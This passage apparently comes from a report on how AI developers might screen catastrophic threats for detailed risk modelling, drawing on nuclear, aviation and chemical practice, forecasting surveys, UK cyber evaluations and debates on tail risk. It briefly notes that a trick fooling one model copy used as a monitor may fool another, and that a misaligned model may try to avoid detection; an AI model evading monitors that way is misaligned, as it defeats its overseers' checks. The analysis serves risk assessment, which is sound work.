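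They can do so for some hazards. To estimate the chance that an airliner on a nearby air route will crash into a plant, the NRC uses this formula:

P = C × N × A ÷ w

C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, and w is the width of the air route in miles. Reviewers have used a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile for commercial aircraft. Take an invented plant with an effective area of 0.02 square miles, beneath a route 10 miles wide that carries 50,000 flights a year:

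0.0000000004 × 50,000 × 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.00000004

That is 1 in 25 million a year, below the target of 1 in 10 million, so the analyst can set the hazard aside. If traffic on the route tripled, the chance would rise to about 1 in 8 million and the analyst would need to study the hazard in more detail. People can count or measure every input, so nobody has to guess at a pilot's intentions. The crash rate, for example, comes from decades of flying.

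The formula doesn't work for hijackings, because a terrorist would aim for the reactor rather than crash at random, and the number of past crashes gives little idea of whether anyone will attempt an attack. The NRC screens accidental crashes by frequency, but since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately flew a large airliner into the plant. Designers can't skip this assessment by arguing that such an attack is unlikely.

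### How the estimate failed at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on the coast of north-eastern Japan, with its four oldest reactors on ground about 10 metres above sea level. Its 1966 permit was based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and to 6.1 metres in 2009.

Under Japan's method for setting these heights, engineers selected the earthquakes they considered well established, relying heavily on historical records, and calculated the wave each would produce. The method had no frequency cutoff like those above, but an earthquake they left out had no effect on the design, as if its probability had been zero.

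In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off the Fukushima coast, including stretches with no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers made a trial calculation on that assumption and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study the question, and built no new defences in the meantime.

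On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It knocked out most of the emergency power, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

| | Height |
|---|---|
| Original design tsunami (1966) | 3.1 m |
| Design tsunami after the 2009 revision | 6.1 m |
| Ground level at the four oldest reactors | 10 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation (2008) | Up to 15.7 m |
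| Actual tsunami (2011) | About 14 to 15 m |

A strict frequency screen would have kept this hazard if TEPCO had used the government panel's figures. The panel put the chance of such an earthquake on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. Even if only 1 in 100 of those earthquakes had sent a wave over the site, the yearly chance would have been about 1 in 50,000, twenty times the 1-in-a-million level in the American standard. The failure came from the estimate TEPCO chose to rely on, and no cutoff could have corrected it.

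The severity would have been easier to agree on. Japan's parliamentary investigation found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that the plant could lose all power if a tsunami reached the level of the site. That conclusion depended on where the generators and switchboards stood, which engineers could check, and not on the dispute about ancient earthquakes. Engineers who started from the loss of power could have estimated the cost of moving or waterproofing a generator without first settling how often such tsunamis came.

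Fukushima is a strong argument against discarding a severe hazard because of one contested estimate. It doesn't show that screening hazards by severity alone would work, since a plant's owner could also imagine a wave of 30 or 100 metres and has to choose some height to plan for.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government assesses risks only up to the "reasonable worst-case scenario". This rule combines impact and likelihood, because planners first exclude the most extreme scenarios as too unlikely, then place the rest on a grid of impact and likelihood. Touzet and colleagues call this semi-quantitative because planners sort risks into bands rather than calculate an expected loss. The top impact band, "catastrophic", begins at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

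A grid like this lets ministers compare a flood with a cyberattack. But it shows each risk as a single point, even though the risk could turn out in many ways. The height of that point depends on which outcomes the planners had already excluded as unreasonable.

The government's planning for epidemics shows how much can depend on that choice. Its 2017 register included a severe scenario for pandemic influenza, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people. For other new infectious diseases, planners drew on outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola and expected up to 100 deaths in Britain. COVID-19 belonged to this second category and killed more than 200,000 people there. The planners had listed the hazard, but the scenario they chose for it was too mild.

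The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's July 2024 report recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. The chemical rule already does this to a limited extent by pairing a severe release with a more likely one. Either approach would suit an AI team deciding how large a biological attack to model.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

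Four factors explain most of the differences in how these fields screen hazards: how long the list of hazards is, whether useful failure data exist, how much the analysis costs, and whether someone might cause harm on purpose.

| Field | List of hazards | Failure data | Cost of analysis | Hostile actors | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Limited by the aircraft's functions | Good for parts, poor for software and crews | High for severe failures | Excluded | Severity |
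| Chemical plants | Limited to listed substances on site | Not needed for the worst case | Low | Not the focus | Severity |
| Medical software | Limited by what the device does | Poor | Moderate | Not the focus | Severity, assuming failure |
| Nuclear plants, external hazards | Long | Good for some hazards, poor for the rarest | High | Handled separately | Frequency |
| Advanced AI | Open-ended | Poor for most catastrophes | High | Central | Varies by developer |

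Of these conditions, AI most clearly lacks a limited list of hazards. An aircraft has a fixed set of functions and a chemical plant has a fixed set of tanks, so their engineers can examine every severe case. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers must anticipate risks from a technology with no single use. Developers have no equivalent of Concorde's 100 failure conditions, so they can't divide the total allowable risk into equal shares and be confident that the shares cover everything.

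Aviation engineers begin with effects, such as the loss of braking, and only later look for the many faults that could cause them. An AI team can do the same by listing outcomes before attacks, as Meta does. AI-related disasters have far fewer possible outcomes than possible causes, so a severity-first list is manageable at the top level, although the number of scenarios grows again once the team asks what could cause each outcome.

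AI developers have little data for estimating probabilities. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on how frequently components have failed, whereas the Frontier Model Forum reports that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. Common cybercrime is a partial exception because there are many past cases. But an AI developer has no equivalent of a crash rate per mile for an AI-assisted pandemic, so its analysts can't estimate the risk precisely enough to apply a floor of 1 in 10 million. Researchers are trying to adapt probabilistic methods to AI, but it isn't yet known how much this will improve the estimates.

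AI models resemble medical software more than valves. Their faults come from how developers built them, so the faults don't appear at a steady rate that an engineer can measure. Touzet and colleagues add that developers train these systems without specifying their inner workings, and so have no complete blueprint to check. The IEC's case for assuming failure during classification therefore applies at least as strongly to AI.

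The FAA's ban on single points of failure is also attractive because it can be applied without estimating a probability. An AI developer could require that no single failed safeguard be enough to allow a catastrophe, but the developer would need to know which safeguards are independent. If a company uses two copies of one model to monitor a third, a trick that gets past one copy may well get past the other, and the FAA's definition would count the two failures as one. Touzet and colleagues think firm guarantees of this kind are hard to give because current models are opaque, and they call for research into systems that developers can prove safe.

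The effort that analysis takes, however, is a reason to screen hazards early. The EPA can require a worst-case calculation for every process because it has fixed the wind speed, the release time and the other main inputs. AI teams have no such standard conditions, so they have to decide for themselves how skilled the attackers are, how much help the model gives and how many people are exposed. Like nuclear engineers, AI developers have a long list of hazards that take a lot of work to analyze, which gives them the same reason to want an early screen. But for most catastrophic threats, they lack the data to justify screening by frequency.

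The last condition, a hostile actor, makes frequency even less suitable for screening misuse threats. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must consider, which lets them treat many failures as independent accidents. If two safeguards each fail independently 1 time in 1,000, both will fail 1 time in a million, but an attacker can disable both on purpose. Attackers also adapt, so a low rate of attempts last year may mean only that the attack was too difficult before a new model came out. A misaligned model that tries to avoid detection poses the same problem.

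For deliberate harm, the closest precedent is the NRC's approach to hijacked airliners, which is to assume the attempt and study what follows. Medical software offers a similar precedent for failures of the model itself. Both support leaving the probability of the initial attempt or failure out of triage, but neither requires a team to ignore later obstacles. An attacker's need for a laboratory or scarce materials is more like the mechanical limit on a pump, which a manufacturer may take into account if it can show that the limit works.

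None of these screens solves the problem of having too many threats to model. Program 1 is the only one that removes hazards without any estimate of frequency. An AI team could copy it by dropping threats that would do little damage even if every safeguard failed. That would remove the minor cases with little effort, but it would leave every scenario that could kill thousands of people.

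## How well the likelihood of AI threats can be estimated

A team has good reason to leave probability out of triage only if its early estimates would be poor. If it could tell in an afternoon that one threat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year and another had a 1 in 10 million chance, ignoring the difference would be wasteful. Researchers have recently made many such estimates for AI threats, and events have tested some of the predictions behind them.

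### How analysts build an estimate

Analysts have no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to count, so they divide a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Their model of ransomware attacks on small firms works roughly like this:

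1. Analysts break the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.
2. They estimate the risk without AI, using records of past attacks. This takes four numbers: how many groups attack, how often each one tries in a year, how likely a try is to succeed, and how much a success costs.
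3. They choose tests of AI models that bear on these numbers. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks.
4. They ask experts how each number would change if criminals had a model that could solve a particular task. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies in between. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
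5. A computer draws a random value for each number from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across the experts. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

The risk model calculates the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying conditional probabilities, one for each step. Because it takes test scores as inputs, analysts can estimate in advance how much a more capable AI would add to the risk. But some steps have no suitable test. There was no good benchmark for tricking an employee, for example, so the researchers used scores on hacking tasks instead.

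The method takes a lot of work. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware model alone, and the researchers approached 43 specialists to recruit nine. For the other eight models, they used a language model to simulate five different experts. A team doing triage could not repeat this for hundreds of candidate threats, so its estimates would be cruder.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a coarser method, based on one that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. Assessors trace a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm in society, then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten. They also record their evidence and assumptions. The researchers chose bands because data on new or rare events are scarce. Assessors also cannot divide a neural network into parts with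 known failure rates, as they can with a power grid.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each factor depends on the ones that feed into it. In a model of phishing, the factors might include how convincing the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how much of the campaign AI automates and how well email filters respond. When evidence about one factor changes, the analyst updates that factor and recalculates the rest.

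### How quickly the uncertainty multiplies

Splitting an estimate into a chain of factors makes it easier to check, but the errors multiply along with the probabilities. For scenario C, the invented threat to 100 million people, the best guesses multiply to 1 in 100,000 a year. The next table adds an invented low and high value for each factor.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
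| The model has the capability | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| Someone attempts the harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The attempt succeeds | 1 in 250 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| The harm reaches full scale | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| All four together | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |

No single factor is uncertain by more than a hundredfold, yet the highest result is 250,000 times the lowest.

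The extremes require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors are unrelated. The errors then partly cancel, and 90% of results fall between roughly 1 in 3 million and 1 in 4,000, which is still a 750-fold range. In practice the errors are often related, because an analyst who overrates attackers will probably overrate both how often they try and how often they succeed. For this reason, Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each run from one expert.

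An estimate can be too rough for one rule but good enough for another. The probability floor of 1 in 10,000 lies inside even the narrower range, so it gives no reliable answer about C. The expected-loss rule does better because, at 1 in 3 million a year, C would still average about 33 deaths, above the cutoff of 10.

The average of the narrower range is about 1 in 13,000, nearly eight times the best guess, because high values raise an average more than low values reduce it. An analyst who multiplies only the best guesses will therefore understate the expected loss. The human experts' estimates for ransomware were skewed in the same way, so strongly that the average loss was above the middle half of the results.

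### Disagreement over a common crime

Ransomware should be one of the easier threats to estimate because there are so many past cases. Even so, Murray and colleagues found that their human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on how much AI adds to total risk.

Most of the disagreement was about quantities. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed more with each other about quantities, and more still when the question assumed a more capable AI. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a guess about the number of criminals has no upper limit.

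Some of the answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer no matter how hard a task the AI could solve. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For biological threats, the main evidence comes from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Survey participants include superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

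For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

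*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists on nearly the same question. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. At least a quarter of the forecasters put the threat below a floor of 1 in 10,000, and another quarter put it at 1 in 100 or higher. A team that consulted only one or two of them could have kept or dropped the threat depending on whom it happened to ask.

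Analysts who estimate the risk step by step get an answer similar to that of the surveys. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It supposes that AI helps with attack plans and raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an average of 12,000 deaths a year. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent because both draw on expert opinion.

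Two other studies found that disagreement is wider for more extreme outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a forecasting tournament held in 2022, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters or sceptics | Specialists or concerned experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
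| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | About 4 |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |

Participants in the AI study were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates is wider than it would be in a random sample. The gap in the pathogen figures grows from 4-fold to 100-fold as the outcome becomes more severe, and this kind of selection does not explain it.

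### Which predictions turned out right

One year's outcome can't show whether a 0.3% forecast was accurate, but researchers have checked several of the predictions about AI that such forecasts depend on.

| Prediction | Specialists | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI would match a top team on the virology test | Mostly after 2030 | Mostly after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
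| Novices who would complete three laboratory tasks with AI help | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% |
| Novices who would complete them with only the internet | 30% (virologists) | 8% | 6.6% |

The laboratory figures come from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. The difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

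Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Raising or lowering all their estimates would not correct both errors. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much help a novice could get now.

The results changed the forecasters' overall view of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 30 kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Their answers moved much closer together, which may be because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

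People also may not revise their estimates as their earlier answers imply. The experts in the first survey said the yearly risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the new panel's median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels had different members and the questions were not identical, but the gap is a reason for caution about estimates of what the risk would be if AI had a given capability. The ransomware model also relies on such estimates.

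Forecasters' records so far give a team little basis for choosing which group to follow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists did better on the tournament's resolved AI questions, having given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, against 9.7% from superforecasters. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closer, though the groups were small. Across all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no connection with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

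The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. If a triage team wants a probability at all, it should therefore collect several independent guesses rather than ask its most senior specialist.

### Estimates that go out of date within months

Even a good estimate can become outdated before anyone uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without human help, and the results of these tests changed greatly during 2026.

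The sequence begins with AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. A press report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, covers a second round of tests, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the December results.

| Date in 2026 | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts; no earlier model had done so |
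| April | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview failed |
| Mid-year | The same two networks | A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy: stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

AISI estimated that the April attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the harder network in all 12 of its runs. A team assessing this threat in March would have had no example of a model completing even the easier attack. In a chain like the one for scenario C, the first factor would have gone from doubtful to nearly certain in nine months.

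The other factors may not have changed as much. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the Zero Energy network had no defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. A real attacker would have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them, then avoid people watching for intruders.

The size of the jump also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Irregular's easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. Analysts who relied on AISI's hardest network would have concluded that the capability had gone from absent to reliable, while those who relied on Irregular's hard challenges would have estimated that it had roughly doubled.

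Access to capable models also changes. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's controls. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the latest advances.

Criminals and spies quickly changed how they used AI during 2025. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, early that year, closely directed an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, investigators had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that left 80–90% of its tactical operations to AI. An analyst using attack records from 2024 would have missed both developments.

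An outdated number is easier to update if the analyst recorded where it came from. Murray and colleagues, for example, can enter a new test score and recalculate. But once models solve nearly every task in a test, the score stops rising even as the models improve, so the analyst needs a harder test and new expert estimates for it.

### Attackers who respond to the estimate

Past frequencies are also misleading when harm is deliberate, because they reflect which methods attackers preferred under the old defenses. Suppose companies suffer 100 attacks a year, 90 through email and 10 through flaws in their software, and then install a filter that stops every email attack. An analyst who treats the attacks as accidents would predict a fall from 100 to 10. But if 60 of the 90 email attackers switch to software flaws, there will be 70 attacks.

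A committee of the US National Research Council made this criticism in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's method for assessing bioterrorism risk. The department had traced attacks through a long chain of events and asked experts for the probability of each one. Some of these events were terrorists' own decisions, such as which pathogen to use, and the department treated them as random, much as an engineer treats the failure of a valve. The committee objected that terrorists are intelligent opponents who adapt to the defences they see. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults.

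The committee wanted analysts to model terrorists as people who choose the attack that best serves their aims. In triage, analysts would then ask which attacks a new AI model would make most attractive, rather than which have been most common. This gives a more relevant estimate, but not necessarily a precise one, because analysts still have to guess what attackers want, and different groups want different things.

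The criticism applies mainly to estimates of how likely an attempt is and which target an attacker would choose, since physical obstacles change less. But Wisakanto and colleagues raise a similar problem for AI systems themselves, which may find and exploit ways to fail that their designers never considered.

### Whether such numbers should influence policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. They describe three ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do, calculating from physical laws, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, and using personal judgement. The first is unavailable because no new technology has ever destroyed humanity, and the second because no comparable theory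 predicts what advanced AI will do. They consider personal judgement too weak a basis for policies that restrict what people may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and nothing happens, both look equally good. The tournament results support this doubt, since accuracy on short-term questions did not predict people's views of long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

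Their argument is about human extinction, and it is weaker for more ordinary threats. Analysts can count ransomware attacks, and biologists can test some of the steps towards an epidemic. For the most severe scenarios, though, a triage team would have to rely mostly on judgement.

People who produce these estimates reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. A team that can model only ten of 500 scenarios will have some idea of which are realistic, and this will affect its choice whether or not anyone writes it down. Murray and colleagues say that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do when one calls a risk "low" and another calls it "moderate". For example, if two experts' estimates for scenario C differ a hundredfold, they may find that they disagree only about how many groups would attempt it.

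This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate enough to exclude a threat. A published number may also seem more reliable than it is. Koessler and colleagues add that limits based on risk estimates give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. That incentive could be stronger at triage, because a low enough estimate would spare the company all further work on the threat.

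### Broad bands instead of a ranking

Analysts can sort some threats into bands of likelihood if the bands are wide enough. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), so AI-assisted fraud belongs among the harms that happen every year. A human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths belongs in a much rarer band. The middle half of forecasters put its probability between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 a year, so a band spanning a factor of ten would be too narrow to cover their estimates.

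Ranking threats within the rarer band is much harder. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. To rank this threat against an epidemic, an analyst first has to predict how fast AI will improve, which forecasters have often got wrong.

Probability bands can also fail to separate threats. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 broad risks over five years. The experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and put 18 of them above 10% if nobody took further precautions. They put dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and competition between developers at 16.6%, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers warn that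 small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Specific scenarios might be easier to separate than these broad categories, since an analyst can look for the obstacles in each one.

The lowest probability band matters most for triage, because a team might stop studying the threats it puts there. A threat belongs in that band only if its highest plausible probability, and not just the best guess, is below the cutoff, as scenario C shows. Very small estimates also depend heavily on the reasoning behind them. A team can best defend the placement when it can name an obstacle that attackers cannot easily avoid, and when outside specialists have checked that a more capable model would not remove that obstacle.

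## The argument that screening on probability neglects the worst outcomes

The case for keeping probability out of triage is mostly about threats in the lowest band of likelihood, which a probability screen would discard. It has five premises:

1. Much of the expected loss may lie in rare, extreme outcomes.
2. Very small probabilities are the least reliable.
3. A team doesn't study the threats it screens out, so it doesn't discover its mistakes.
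4. The people who do the screening may gain from calling a threat unlikely.
5. Modelling a threat costs little compared with missing a catastrophe.

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and some of it supports a lower probability floor rather than none.

### How much of the loss lies in the tail

Of the invented scenarios that have a probability estimate, C accounts for about 90% of the expected deaths, and a probability floor of 1 in 10,000 a year removes it. Whether real threats follow this pattern depends on how quickly probability falls as the harm grows. If each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event five times rarer, events that kill about 10,000 people contribute twice as many expected deaths as events that kill about 1,000, and the contribution doubles again with each further tenfold rise. If each tenfold rise makes an event 20 times rarer, the contribution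 halves each time, and the deadliest events add little to the expected deaths.

Nobody has the data to tell which pattern AI catastrophes follow. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that, for some dangers, the lack of data is itself a reason to expect the tail to dominate. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his result the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people should give up today to protect a future that might turn out disastrously poor:

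1. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. Its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. If analysts knew how widely future outcomes could vary, they could draw a bell curve on which extreme losses become improbable faster than they become worse. The expected loss would be finite.
3. In practice they have to estimate that spread from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for every spread that could have produced the data, the curve has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme losses are still rare but much less rare than on the bell curve.
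4. Far enough into the tail, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the total over all outcomes is infinite.

Let y be the fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a fall of size y shrinks roughly like 1/yᵐ, where m grows with the amount of evidence. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηy), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. The exponential eventually overtakes yᵐ however large m is, and more data only increases the y at which this happens.

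An infinite loss can't guide a decision, so Weitzman limited how bad the future could be to a loss comparable to the end of civilisation. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on the limit, and nobody knows where to set it. He called the usual practice of ignoring outcomes below a probability cutoff "arbitrary and problematic", and admitted that he did not know how much extra caution his theorem justified.

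William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used a simplified version to show that it holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. He measured the tail of economic disasters using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, whereas Weitzman had suggested that 2 was plausible. Nordhaus also objected to letting the harm grow without limit, because a society that reasoned this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit the Earth.

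Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, later found mixed evidence for the theorem in estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three climate-economy models did not support it, and the third did so only when it gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. Previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

The theorem doesn't literally apply to a triage rule that counts deaths. A death toll can't exceed the world's population, and the expected-loss rule weights each death equally, so expected deaths can't be infinite. But Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars, and Nordhaus agreed that rare events can sometimes be extremely important.

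Nordhaus also described a way to check whether they are. Suppose officials write building rules for earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year. They can repeat the analysis with a cutoff of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and see whether the rules keep changing. A triage team can do the same with its probability floor. For the invented scenarios, with the 1,000-death severity floor still in place, the results are:

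| Probability floor, per year | Scenarios kept | Expected deaths per year they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | A, D | 52 |
| 1 in 100,000 | A, C, D | 1,052 |
| 1 in 1 million | A, C, D | 1,052 |
| 1 in 1 billion | A, C, D, E | 1,053 |

The first tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the covered loss by 20. A further ten-thousandfold cut adds one death a year to that loss. On these numbers, the team should lower its floor but has little reason to abolish it. This assumes E's chance is 1 in a billion.

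### When the estimate is smaller than the chance of a mistake

Three researchers at Oxford explained why nobody should take such a number at face value. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, a report that puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion gives its probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The overall probability has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

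P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate for E rests on a flawed argument, and that in that case the true figure is 1 in 10,000 a year:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The overall chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. E's expected loss rises from 1 to about 101 deaths a year. This is above the cutoff of 10, so the expected-loss rule would now keep E, but the floor of 1 in 10,000 would still remove it.

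The chance that a triage estimate contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also give people more chances to make a mistake. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth in a certain way was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

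The other assumption, that E's true chance would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument failed, is much harder to defend. When Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, they acknowledged that people have very little idea what this number should be. The result for E depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | True chance per year if it is | Expected deaths per year | Result with a cutoff of 10 |
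|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,001 | keep |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 101 | keep |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 | keep |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2 | drop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | drop |

In the last row, the argument is flawed but its conclusion is still right. Something like this happened with RHIC, whose safety case relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier figure.

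Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction for extra uncertainty will raise an estimate of 1 in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall, even though extra uncertainty could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it. By the same reasoning, the correction matters little for ordinary risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

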